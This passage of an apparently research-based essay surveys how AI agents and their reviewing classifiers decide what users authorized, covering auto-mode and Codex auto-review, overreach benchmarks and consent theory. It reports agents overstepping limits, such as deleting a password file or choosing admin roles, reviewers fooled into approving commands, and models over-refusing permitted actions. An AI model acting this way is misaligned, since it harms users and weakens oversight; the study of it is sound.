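The classifier sometimes compares the action with the user's request correctly. In one case, an Anthropic employee asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

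Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to prevent the error, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits. It now explains in its documentation that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. This is a good rule, but the March instructions already contained one much like it, so stating such a rule evidently doesn't ensure that the classifier follows it.

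Some effects don't show in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete old build files and build the program again. Each project has its own file defining what "clean" deletes, so the same command removes only the build files in one project but also removes the source code and its history in another. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command can't distinguish these cases.

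Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command there. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of what happened, and restores the snapshot if the model rejects the command. On tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended badly with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. The method works for files, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. The reviewing model must also still work out *K*, even when *D* is known exactly.

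### OpenAI's version

OpenAI added a similar feature, auto-review, to its programming agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit project files and run commands but can't reach the internet. It needs approval to act outside the sandbox, and auto-review sends the request to a second model instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of the feature's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The second model approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven.

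OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox's limits stay the same, and only who answers the agent's questions changes.

Codex's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. Besides the user's messages and the tool calls, it reads tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can look things up. It could therefore check whether job abc123 was on the list. It is also more exposed to the agent's justifications and to planted instructions. Anthropic's tests supported leaving out tool outputs and the agent's messages, but they don't show that OpenAI's reviewer would benefit from the same choice.

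The two companies also treat the user's words similarly. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer can let low- and medium-risk actions proceed if its policy allows them. High-risk actions need "enough user authorization", and the reviewer always denies critical ones. For each reviewed action, the Codex app can show the user a risk level and an assessment of how far she authorized it.

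A user who disagrees with a denial can approve the action herself. Her approval covers one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again. The reviewer treats even this explicit approval only as evidence, and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Letting the reviewer refuse again makes sense if the policy comes from her employer. On her own computer, it looks more like a limit on what OpenAI will let its agent do.

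In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. This is a weak test if users approve nearly everything, as in Claude Code, where they accept 93% of prompts. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, but this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from real incidents. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

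### Do reviewers respond to permission or to danger?

A reviewer model that blocks every refund will stop every unauthorized one, so counting the bad actions it blocks doesn't show whether it can tell authorized refunds from unauthorized ones. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen et al., 2026) presents a test that such a reviewer would fail. Each of its 50 scenarios has versions that share the same operation, including the amount and recipient, and differ only in the evidence about permission. In one version, for example, an employee may issue refunds of up to $100, so a $75 refund is allowed. Other versions may narrow or withdraw the permission.

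Two of eight guardrails (models or programs that check an agent's actions) judged every test case correctly. The other six made errors, often both approving forbidden operations and blocking authorized ones. A filter designed to catch harmful content approved 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, presumably because an unauthorized refund contains nothing offensive.

Some guardrails also looked stricter than they were because they often failed to answer in the required format, and the software counted a missing answer as a block. Fixing the format let many authorized operations through, but in some runs it also made the guardrail reject operations it had approved before. In a larger set of questions about formal access rules, a second reviewer removed the best model's only wrong approval but rejected 171 legitimate requests.

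The two perfect scores suggest that a capable model can recognize permission when someone has written it down along with the relevant policy. Auto mode's task is harder because it has to decide whether a casual sentence counts as permission.

Models can be too strict even when they are given the evidence. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested models in 30 configurations on written descriptions of 106 workplace decisions, not on live tasks. The models held back 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed, and allowed only 1.0% of those they should have held back. All 30 configurations refused a credit-limit increase that had already passed signed fairness checks. Serdar and Mertayak acknowledge that the cases where the model should have allowed the action may simply have been harder.

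These models were too strict when the required documentation was complete, while auto mode was often too lenient when the request was vague. The systems and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion. One possible explanation for the difference is that reviewing models respond more to how dangerous an action looks than to whether anyone permitted it, but neither study tested that.

### A grant or a predicted grant?

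When a reviewer approves a force-push, it may be recognizing a grant, meaning that the user gave permission in words that, reasonably read, cover the action. Or it may be relying on a predicted grant, which is a judgment that she would say yes if asked.

A user may not have authorized an action even if a model predicts that she would, as with Alice's electricity bill. Conversely, a programmer who types "force-push this branch" has authorized the push, even if she would have refused had she known about her colleague's new work.

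Some systems openly predict what the user would allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would let an agent share particular data. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it was confident. Without the user's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%. A system like this may spare people many permission prompts, but a prediction that a user would share her address with a shop isn't permission to share it, even if she has given it to other shops before.

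Auto mode more plausibly checks whether the user granted permission. Its rules are based on what the user said, and one earlier approval doesn't establish a pattern. Explicit words also carry great weight. *Ajar*, a 2026 comparison of agent defenses, describes a test in which researchers got Claude Code to propose particular tool calls by placing an instruction in the developer's part of the prompt. Auto mode denied some of the calls. When the researchers moved the instruction into the user's message, auto mode allowed all of them.

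A human assistant who is unsure what "the usual order" means may get it wrong, but working it out is still interpreting an instruction rather than making a prediction. If a model reviewer applies the Restatement's test for actual authority well, it finds the same authority that a careful human assistant would.

The argument that using auto mode means agreeing to whatever the classifier approves is weaker, because many users never chose auto mode, which is now the default. Those who did choose it wanted a check on the agent, and wanting a check doesn't mean agreeing to every action it fails to stop.

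One reason to call the classifier's judgment a prediction is that many approvals don't rest on the user's words. The classifier can allow an action the user never mentioned if it matches no denial rule. The designers assume she wouldn't mind, which is usually a safe assumption.

OpenAI's phrase "enough user authorization" also sounds more like a description of evidence than of a grant, because evidence can be stronger or weaker, while Alice either authorized the payment to Bob or didn't. Defenders of the grant view can fairly reply that a reasonable assistant also wants clearer words before doing something drastic.

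OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests also favor models that anticipate people's reactions. OpenAI compared its reviewer's decisions with what users had approved, and Anthropic's cases of overreach include actions that employees had refused. Jing and colleagues instead took the right answers from written policies and evidence of permission, so their test measures whether a model recognizes that permission was given.

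They also found that some reviewers gave different verdicts when rerun on the same case. The user's authorization can't have changed between runs, so a reviewer's verdict is at most a finding that the user authorized the action and can't itself authorize it.

Both descriptions fit auto mode, but for different approvals. When the user's message names the action, the classifier recognizes a grant of permission. When the classifier approves an action because the risk is low or most people would want it, it is predicting that the user would grant permission, and a log that records the action as "authorized by the user" is wrong. Prediction is a sensible basis for approving actions that are easy to undo, since a wrong guess does little harm. For dangerous actions, both companies' policies require something closer to a grant. A classifier that accepts "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push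 has relied on a prediction where its own rules required permission from the user.

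## Requests that are ambiguous or leave things open

Auto mode did badly on requests that made the user's goal clear but not the target or the extent of the change. People often write such requests because they can't list everything that might matter. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that these omissions aren't random. People often leave out whatever seems obvious to them, but it may not be obvious to an agent.

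### Four kinds of openness

An ambiguous request has two or more separate meanings. "Delete the photos and videos from March" may cover only the photos and videos from March, or every photo the user owns plus the March videos. The user meant one of these, and an agent that picks the other could destroy years of photos.

A vague request has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Suppose a user asks an agent to archive old emails. A message from 2015 is old and one from this morning isn't, but no exact age separates old emails from the rest. Asking the user what she meant may not help, since she may never have had a cutoff in mind and would have to choose one to answer.

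An underspecified request, in the narrow sense, leaves out a detail. "Book me a flight to Boston on Friday" has one meaning and no vague terms, but twenty flights may fit it. The user may be happy with any of them, or she may have forgotten to mention her meeting at noon.

Users sometimes make requests through indirect speech. "Can we fix this?" is grammatically a question about whether a repair is possible, but people often use such questions to ask for the repair. Anthropic instructs auto mode's classifier to treat it as a question. If that is wrong, the user has to ask again, whereas the opposite mistake gives her a change she never requested. Having to ask again does much less harm, which is a good reason for Anthropic's choice even though many English speakers would mean the question as a request.

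*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that a model is more likely to miss an omitted detail than a double meaning because the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its words, while nothing in the words marks an omission. The model may then assume a value for the missing detail without saying so. Some ambiguities don't show in the words either. "Pay Bob" looks clear even if the user has two contacts named Bob, so an agent often has to check the user's data to discover that a request leaves something open.

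### Two requests, reading by reading

The request "Clean up old branches" leaves three things open. "Clean up" almost certainly means "delete", but "old" is vague, and the request omits where the branches are and whose they are.

| Left open | Narrow reading | Broad reading | If the agent wrongly picks the broad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as old | Long untouched, and already merged into the main version | Long untouched | Unfinished work may disappear |
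| Where | The user's own machine | The shared server too | Colleagues lose the shared copy |
| Whose | Branches she created | Everyone's | The agent deletes work that may not be hers to delete |

Three choices with two options each give eight readings, even with the number of months that counts as "long" left unsettled. A deletion that all eight permit is authorized whichever one she had in mind. Here, that covers her own branches, on her own machine, that are merged and long untouched. The agent can delete those and ask about the rest, which delays her only a little if she wanted more deleted.

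On a shared computing cluster, a job is a program that runs for hours or days. If a user says "Cancel my job" and has exactly one running, the agent can look it up and the request is clear. If she has two, such as a training run and a backup, the two possible readings call for entirely different actions. An agent that guesses wrong throws away hours of work and leaves the unwanted job running.

She may also have no job running under her name, only one with a similar name, like the job the agent picked in Anthropic's incident. A colleague may have submitted that job for both of them, or her own job may have already finished, leaving nothing to cancel. If the job runs every night, she may want to stop tonight's run or the whole schedule. These readings overlap again, since both include stopping tonight's run, so the agent can do that and ask whether to keep the schedule.

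### A missing fact or a missing permission

An agent may know everything it needs to carry out an action and still lack permission for it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) builds a test around this difference. If a folder contains two files called `final_report.pdf`, an agent that asks which one the user means is missing a fact, whereas an agent that asks "May I permanently delete this file?" knows the file and needs permission.

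Agents can often find missing facts by themselves. A search of the cluster might show that job abc123 is the only one with a similar name, that it started at 9:14 and that it belongs to a colleague. These facts identify the job, but they don't give the user the right to cancel it. An agent could mistake identifying the job for progress toward permission to cancel it.

A user's answer can both identify an action and authorize it. If the agent asks which of her two jobs to cancel and she replies "the backup", she has identified the job and authorized the cancellation. A plain "yes" may authorize an action without settling the details. When a test run ended with a question, Pochampally had software reply with a fixed approval. The models went ahead 97.5% of the time after simple permission questions, 65.0% after questions that offered an alternative, and 33.3% after questions about timing. The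 lower rates are reasonable because "yes" doesn't tell the agent which alternative or time the user prefers.

### PAuth without the rewording

PAuth got its perfect score on tasks that Sharma and colleagues had first made fully specific. With the original wording, it accepted 71 of the 100 tasks without involving the user and asked her permission for the other 29. If a task's text doesn't determine some value, the server's model writes a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the call always goes to the user for permission.

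One original request was to check and update next month's rent payment. The new version adds that the scheduled transaction with the subject "Rent" should be set to 1200.00. Another was to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with details in a message from Bob to Alice. In the new version, the user names the colleague as Dora, gives her email address and lists two channels, "general" and "random".

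Sharma and colleagues consider such gaps small and expect agents to close them before submitting a task. A model can copy Dora's address from a message. But if it also decides that "general" and "random" are the necessary channels, the user has authorized that choice only if she reads and accepts the new text, or if she was content to leave the choice to the agent. The 29% figure is probably too low for everyday use, because benchmark writers need each task to have a right answer.

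PAuth can't guess at a missing value, because its check has no way to accept a guess. Most agents can.

### How often agents guess

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of wording. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting stale branches. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the purpose, how exactly they identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same. The team overlaps with the one that stress-tested auto mode.

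When requests identified the target with a vague description like "the old one" instead of its exact name, the share of runs in which the agents acted fell only slightly, from 70.9% to 59.5%. Among the runs in which they acted, the share in which they did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. The last figure is so low partly because of how the test was designed. Several objects matched the vaguest descriptions, and the agents could have found out which one was right only by asking, which they mostly didn't do.

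Danger also made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% of those where it would have spread to a shared or live system. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target raises an obvious question, such as which of four branches to delete, whereas a dangerous setting doesn't point to any particular missing fact. If so, agents ask mainly to get information and rarely to get permission. The models tested were small or are now dated, so current ones may do better.

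### Overreach on ordinary tasks

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) measures how often programming agents do more than a harmless request calls for. Each of its 500 scenarios has a request, a set of files and a list of actions that count as overreach. In one, the user casually asks the agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are project files, two are trash, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

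The controls are better than usual for this kind of test. Software played through each candidate scenario in a cautious, a moderate and an overeager way, and kept it only if the cautious version triggered fewer violations than the overeager one. The test recorded the agents' use of built-in file tools as well as typed commands. It used fixed rules rather than another language model to decide whether a run went too far. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the rules had missed no overreach, but that about a quarter of the runs they had flagged were acceptable. All of these false alarms came from one of the 24 scenario types.

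The best-known result comes from a smaller set of 76 scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except for a block of text stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overreached with that block, but did so in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) without it. Removing the block had a similar effect with Sonnet 4.6, raising the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%.

These 76 scenarios were hand-picked, and Qu and colleagues treat the increase as an upper bound. In the larger set, which also varied the style of the request, the number of distracting files and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. A repeat of the small test with a third model gave 6.6% without the statement, compared with 21.1% for the first. A written limit clearly helps in situations chosen to tempt an agent, but how much it helps in ordinary work is much less certain.

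Both versions of a scenario use the same list of forbidden actions, but only one version tells the agent what the limits are. In the other, the limits depend on the designers' view of what the user would have meant. An assistant who had opened `.env.old` and seen the passwords would leave it alone, but one who saw only a file with "old" in its name during a cleanup might reasonably take it for trash. A careful assistant would still look before deleting it.

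The same seven researchers then built *SNARE*, a tool to provoke more of this behavior (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They ran four agent programs with each of five models, 500 times per combination, and recorded overreach in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. They call this an elicitation rate and say it isn't a natural base rate, so it doesn't show how often agents overreach in ordinary tasks. SNARE steers its runs toward the kinds of scenario that have produced the most overreach so far, and adds text or files that nudge the agent to overreach. It also counts any unexpected new or deleted file as overreach, including ones the user would have accepted.

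The two studies got opposite results for OpenHands, an agent program that tends to ask before continuing. It had the lowest rates in the first study and the highest in SNARE. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 1.1% in the first study and 42.8% in SNARE. The steering probably isn't the main reason, because SNARE's rates didn't rise as it learned where to look. The broader counting rule and the added pressure seem more likely causes. Under that rule, a program that leaves working files behind would score badly even if the user didn't mind them. Until someone separates these causes, a ranking of agent programs by overreach will be of little use.

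Newer models still overreach. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 286 tasks built from 44 real cases. Three of the four completed about 95% of the tasks, but the agents overreached in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The similarity to SNARE's figure is coincidental, because this study counted only actions that its designers had listed in advance as going too far and would have missed any others. The overall rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

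### When models ask first

In the same test, agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. A simulated user answered their questions and refused proposals that went too far, but never volunteered where the limits were. Zhang and colleagues didn't assign which agents would ask questions, so the runs with questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The difference persisted after they adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the subject area.

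*AM-Bench* (2026) suggests that clarifying questions are of limited help. With most of the agent programs it covers, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs. Answering their questions was estimated mainly to help them complete more tasks, with little reduction in violations of the task's constraints. An agent can ask what the user wants and complete the task, yet still violate a constraint that it didn't ask about.

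DelegationBench looks more closely at what makes models ask. In each of its 156 short scenarios, a model sees a request, some context and a proposed action, and must choose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ninety-six of the scenarios are paired, and the two in each pair differ in one feature. In one pair, the proposed action after a request to clean up generated files is either to move a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. In another, the proposed calendar change is the same, but the user either says "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" or asks for a review of the calendar and a report of any conflicts.

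The ten models' willingness to act depended most on whether the user had requested the action. It fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when she hadn't, and by 17 to 63 points when the action was made irreversible. The evidence for the effect of irreversibility is weaker, because 13 of the 24 pairs about reversibility or the consequences of a mistake also differed in some other way.

All ten models asked the user less often when they had to do the task themselves than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments, but asked in only 4.2% of runs when it had tools and had to act. Pochampally can't say why, because the two settings differed in several ways. When doing the task, the models had to construct their own action and received no reminder about permission, although they always had a tool for asking.

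This modestly supports auto mode's arrangement, in which one model acts and another judges, because a model that would never have stopped to ask might still object when it sees the action as a proposal. It also means that tests in which models only judge may make agents look more careful than they are.

### Five rules for filling a gap

Most proposals for how an agent should handle a gap in a request use one of five rules or a mixture of them.

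Under strict construction, the agent does only what the words undeniably cover. This works well for a request to delete old branches, where the agent deletes only those that every reading permits. It works badly for "tell Dana that Friday works", because the agent has to look up Dana's address, which the user didn't mention. IBAC's strict mode, which came close to this rule, completed only a third of its tasks without asking for more permissions. PAuth's strictness about values led it to ask a question in 29 out of 100 tasks.

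Under the Restatement's rule, the agent follows the reasonable reading, so Dana's address is no problem. The calendar request is harder. A user who asks for a report of conflicts hasn't asked anyone to move a meeting, but some assistants would move an obviously misplaced one and mention it in the report. DelegationBench's three annotators, all computer science students, all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. In eight of the 12 scenarios where the user had asked for something narrower than the proposed action, a majority still favored acting. The annotators may have been judging whether the user would be pleased rather than whether she had given permission.

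If we take the majority view of the three students as the reasonable reading, models apply the rule unevenly. The models held back in 19% to 29% of the scenarios where most of the students would have acted, and acted in 20% to 59% of the scenarios where most would have held back. Three students are too few to settle what is reasonable, but their disagreement is still informative.

An agent can also choose the least powerful action that would be sufficient. If a user asked it to let a colleague see a document, it would give the colleague permission to read the document but not to edit it. The rule doesn't help with "cancel my job" when the user has two jobs, because cancelling either one takes the same command and power. The agent also has to know what is sufficient, which the user often hasn't said. If a user asks it to delete branches, deleting only the local ones is enough if the user meant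 those, but otherwise leaves the task unfinished. Two reviewers who checked a sample of actions in DelegationBench found six that were narrower or safer than the proposed action, and judged all six to be safer but not equivalent to it. An agent that follows this rule asks few questions, but users have to ask again when the smaller action isn't enough.

A stricter version of the same caution lets the agent fill gaps only with actions that someone can undo. The agent would move an unwanted file to the Trash but ask before deleting it permanently. Sending an email can't be undone, so the agent would have to ask whenever a request for an email leaves anything open, even the greeting. The rule is harder to apply when a faulty job is overwriting the user's data and the agent isn't sure it's the one she asked to cancel, because cancelling the wrong job and letting the damage continue are both irreversible.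 An action that is easy to undo may also still be unauthorized, such as moving a colleague's files without permission when he could simply move them back.

Finally, the agent can ask the user. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents asked in 31.8% of runs on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 asked in 45.6%. An agent that asked about every gap would ask far more often. It would do worst when the user is asleep and can't answer while the faulty job runs. Asking also doesn't guarantee restraint, since agents that had asked still had an overreach rate of 14.0%.

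*LHAW* (2026) proposes that an agent ask the user only when the information is worth more than the interruption. In the simplest version, the agent should ask if *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that its best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is wrong, and *c* is the loss from interrupting the user.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure which job the user means, and a wrong cancellation would waste $200 of computing. The expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × $200 = $20, so if a question costs a dollar's worth of her time, the agent should ask. Deleting the wrong merged branch on her own machine might cost only a dollar, because she could restore it in a minute. The expected loss is then ten cents, and the agent should go ahead. No one has good values for *c*, and *LHAW* doesn't measure it. The estimate of *p* is also a problem, because it comes from the same model that may have missed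 the gap in the request.

The formula can help an agent choose among the things that a request may reasonably mean, but it can't add to them. For example, paying Alice's overdue electricity bill has a low expected loss, and she would be pleased, so *pL* < *c*. An agent that relied on the formula alone would pay the bill even though she never asked it to.

An agent should therefore first look up whatever facts it can. If the possible readings of the request overlap, it can then do the part they share. Where they differ, it should ask, unless a wrong guess would do very little harm and affect nobody else. When the user can't be reached, it is usually best to take the least damaging reversible step, such as pausing a job if the cluster allows it, though pausing a stranger's job would still need permission.

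### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells a model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It also recommends controlling side effects to reduce the harm from mistakes in carrying out a task. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling effects on the real world. Under this approach, an agent mainly acts on a reasonable reading of the request and asks only about assumptions that matter.

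Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives similar guidance. Under it, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and pay attention to goals and standards that the user hasn't stated. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid stopping for an answer, such as by making choices that people can see and reverse. It should take special care before a destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

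Both companies thus leave the hardest judgment to the model: when a gap matters enough to ask about. They could not easily be more specific in a document meant for every possible task, but a user or an employer can be. When Pochampally gave three models written policies that settled each case, the models chose correctly between acting and asking 97.3% to 100% of the time.

A team could use this to close the most common gaps. Its instructions might define an old branch as a merged branch with no changes in six months, and forbid deletions on the server without a separate request. "Clean up old branches" would then be nearly as clear as a request that listed the branches by name. This won't work for every gap. Auto mode's classifier interpreted vague approvals too broadly despite a rule against it, because applying that rule, unlike checking a six-month cutoff, required judging what the user's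 words covered.

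## Permissions the user did not foresee

A request can leave nothing open and still lead to something the user never imagined. Suppose Alice bakes cakes at home and wants a website. One morning she finds that the name alicebakes.com costs $15 a year, and she tells her agent, "Register alicebakes.com for me." Only one name fits her words, and anyone in the business would know what she wants. But she has never registered a name before, and she could be in for a surprise:

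- The seller asks for a login. The agent has come across her password in a file of private notes, and uses it. This is an unforeseen means.
- The seller lists the owner of every name in a public directory, so registering the name publishes her home address. This is an unforeseen effect.
- The agent doesn't pay until the evening, and by then the price has doubled to $30. This is an unforeseen circumstance.

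The cases differ in who could have noticed the problem. An agent that logs in with a password from someone's notes has all the information it needs to stop and ask. In the directory case, the agent may know no more than Alice does. In the price case, the agent learns something new after Alice has turned to other things, so only the agent can react. Under the Restatement, authority lapses once the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer agree, a rule meant for changes like this.

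Unforeseen effects can also be impossible to undo. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, quotes Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, who says that an agent given access to a credit card can read every past transaction within a second. The user can withdraw the access later, but can't take back what the agent has already read.

### What a person consents to

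Philosophers study a closely related problem about consent. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, defines the scope of someone's consent as the range of actions they permit by giving it. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates the problem by asking whether a friend with permission to stay in her summer home while she is away may bring a partner or a dog.

On one view, consent covers whatever the person intended to permit. Consent gives people control over what others may do to them, and they would have little control if their permission could extend beyond what they meant. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, go further and hold that consent is simply an attitude, which can change what others may do even if the person never communicates it.

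Alice never thought about passwords or directories, so by this standard she permitted neither the login nor the listing. She permitted the $30 payment only if she meant to pay whatever the name cost, rather than $15. She may be unable to say which she meant, because she had no reason to choose between them when she typed the request.

Dougherty rejects the idea that intention sets the limit. In Woodard's version of one objection, a host tells a friend, "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the friend's dog is a Labrador. The friend may still bring it, even if the host privately wanted no Labradors, because the public meaning of the words determines what the host permitted. By that standard, Alice's request covers the $30, since she set no limit. It also covers the directory listing if people in the business understand "register" to include one. It probably doesn't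 cover the password, because a request to register a name doesn't normally include permission to use passwords from private notes.

A stricter standard, inspired by the rules on informed consent in medicine, might require the person to know what she is authorizing, but to be workable it has to be limited to facts that would matter to her decision. If consent covered only what Alice knew, she would have authorized none of the three surprises. She also knew nothing about the technical steps that registering any name involves, so she could authorize almost nothing. English law is more lenient still in medical cases. A patient's consent to an operation is real once she understands in broad terms what it involves, and a surgeon who then fails to mention a risk may be negligent but hasn't operated without her consent.

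#### Dougherty's answer

Dougherty treats consent as behavior that expresses a person's will about what someone else does. According to Woodard, this includes requests as well as statements of permission. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, gives the example of someone who takes a neighbor's dog out of the house because the neighbor asked them to walk it. The request is an excellent defense if anyone challenges the dog walker. This supports the idea behind PAuth that asking can itself give permission. But a request doesn't always give permission. In one of Dougherty's cases, a monarch orders a subject to kill a royal swan but expressly refuses permission, in order to make the subject guilty of treason whether or not they obey.

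Dougherty's rule for scope, the Due Diligence Principle, turns on evidence about how to interpret what the person said. An action falls within the scope of X's consent to Y if

- X has consented and has not taken it back;
- the reliable evidence available to Y sufficiently supports the interpretation that X means the consent to apply to this action; and
- the evidence still supports it after Y has made whatever inquiries Y has a duty to make.

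Evidence counts as available even if Y hasn't noticed it. If an agent loads a page with a notice about the public directory, it has that evidence even if the model ignores the notice. How much support an interpretation needs depends partly on how harmful a misunderstanding would be. Social conventions, earlier dealings and knowledge of the person can all affect the interpretation, and none automatically outweighs the others.

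On this principle, the agent must ask Alice before using the password, since asking takes only a moment and she wrote her notes for herself. If the seller's page mentions the directory, the agent must also ask before registering the name. It can probably spend the $30 without asking, because the sum is small and someone else might take the name while the agent waits for a reply.

| What settles the scope | Using the password | Publishing her address | Paying $30 |
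|---|---|---|---|
| Her intention | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if she meant to pay whatever it cost |
| Her words | Probably not covered | Covered if registering normally includes it | Covered |
| Her knowledge | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The evidence, as Dougherty proposes | Covered only if she agrees when asked | Not covered if the seller's page mentions it | Probably covered |

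All four rows count against the password. They differ most on the address. A developer who goes by the words alone will publish it, though Alice neither intended that nor knew she was allowing it.

#### Did she consent, or was the agent careless?

Ichikawa thinks Dougherty has merged two separate questions. He takes up Dougherty's case of a patient who agrees to a procedure in faltering English. The doctor's evidence isn't good enough, so by the Due Diligence Principle the patient hasn't consented to a biopsy. If the doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks, the evidence may become good enough, and the biopsy comes within the scope of the consent even though the patient has done nothing in the meantime.

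Suppose the agent has no idea at two o'clock whether Alice minds the listing, and at ten past finds an old email in which she told a printer to put her home address on flyers. Under the principle, her two o'clock request would also start to cover the listing ten minutes later. Ichikawa would say that she either consented or didn't when she made the request, and that weak evidence gives the other person a separate duty to check. Someone who doesn't check acts recklessly, but may still have consent.

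He also thinks the principle demands too many checks. If a doctor with a foreign degree works among xenophobic patients, it may be an open question whether any given patient means to accept a foreign-trained doctor. Under the principle, the doctor would have to investigate each patient's prejudices, or every operation would count as an assault. Similarly, an agent could not be useful if it had to rule out every objection a user might plausibly have.

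Woodard makes the related complaint that the principle is hard to apply. It requires people to weigh conventions, personal history, stakes and the cost of investigating, and two people in a dispute will often weigh these differently. She also objects that Dougherty lets people control whether they consent but not what they consent to, without fully explaining why the two differ.

Ichikawa's separation suits permission systems better. A record of an agent's action should show separately whether the user permitted it and whether the agent had good enough grounds to think so. An agent that publishes Alice's address without checking has acted badly, even if she had meant to allow it. But before it acts, the agent has only the evidence to go on, and at that point Dougherty's test is close to the right one. The test leaves a practical problem for software, because looking for evidence of what Alice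 would accept may mean reading her email, which she may not have permitted either.

### Bound by a purchase she didn't authorize

The law has to protect the seller as well as Alice. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, approved its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and countries can choose to enact it. The model law covers contracts that people make or perform with computer systems, including AI agents, that can act without a person reviewing each step. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide to each article.

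Article 7 covers attribution, which means deciding whose action it was. The parties to a contract can agree on how to decide this. If they haven't, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if she was unaware of the individual operations. Nobody has to establish what she was thinking, and she can't deny that the action was hers merely because the outcome was unexpected. The guide explains that automated systems are tools with no will or legal personality, so their output must be attributed to a person.

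The $30 purchase is therefore Alice's. Attribution doesn't settle what follows from it, though, and countries can add an optional article 8 on unexpected actions. Under that article, the seller may not rely on the purchase if two things are true:

- Alice could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the seller knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

Neither condition seems to hold for the $30 price. Prices change, and the seller had no way to tell that she was counting on $15. If the agent had malfunctioned and offered $30,000 for a name priced at $30, both would probably hold. The first condition depends on what someone in her position could reasonably have expected, not on what she actually expected. The guide adds that information about how the system works may be relevant here, though users might not readily understand it.

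Whether Alice is bound by a purchase does not depend on whether she gave permission. As with apparent authority, she would probably be bound by the $30 purchase even if she had told the agent to spend no more than $20, because the seller never saw that limit. She could also get out of a purchase she fully authorized if a consumer law lets her cancel online orders within a few days. A developer who cites the Model Law to show that a user "approved" an action is confusing being bound by the action with having permitted it.

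It makes sense to treat the purchase as hers because she chose to use the agent and the seller can't look inside it. The guide starts from the principle that a party who uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output, and article 8 only softens that principle. The Model Law doesn't affect agency law, consumer protection law, or any claim she has against the company that provides the agent, so she won't necessarily bear the final cost. On the consumer side, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) notes that the European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants in 2025.

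The drafters considered a rule on what users intend or know when their systems act. One suggestion was to infer this from how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which the user started it. But they left the matter to judges because existing legal requirements vary so much.

### Muse and the keyboard

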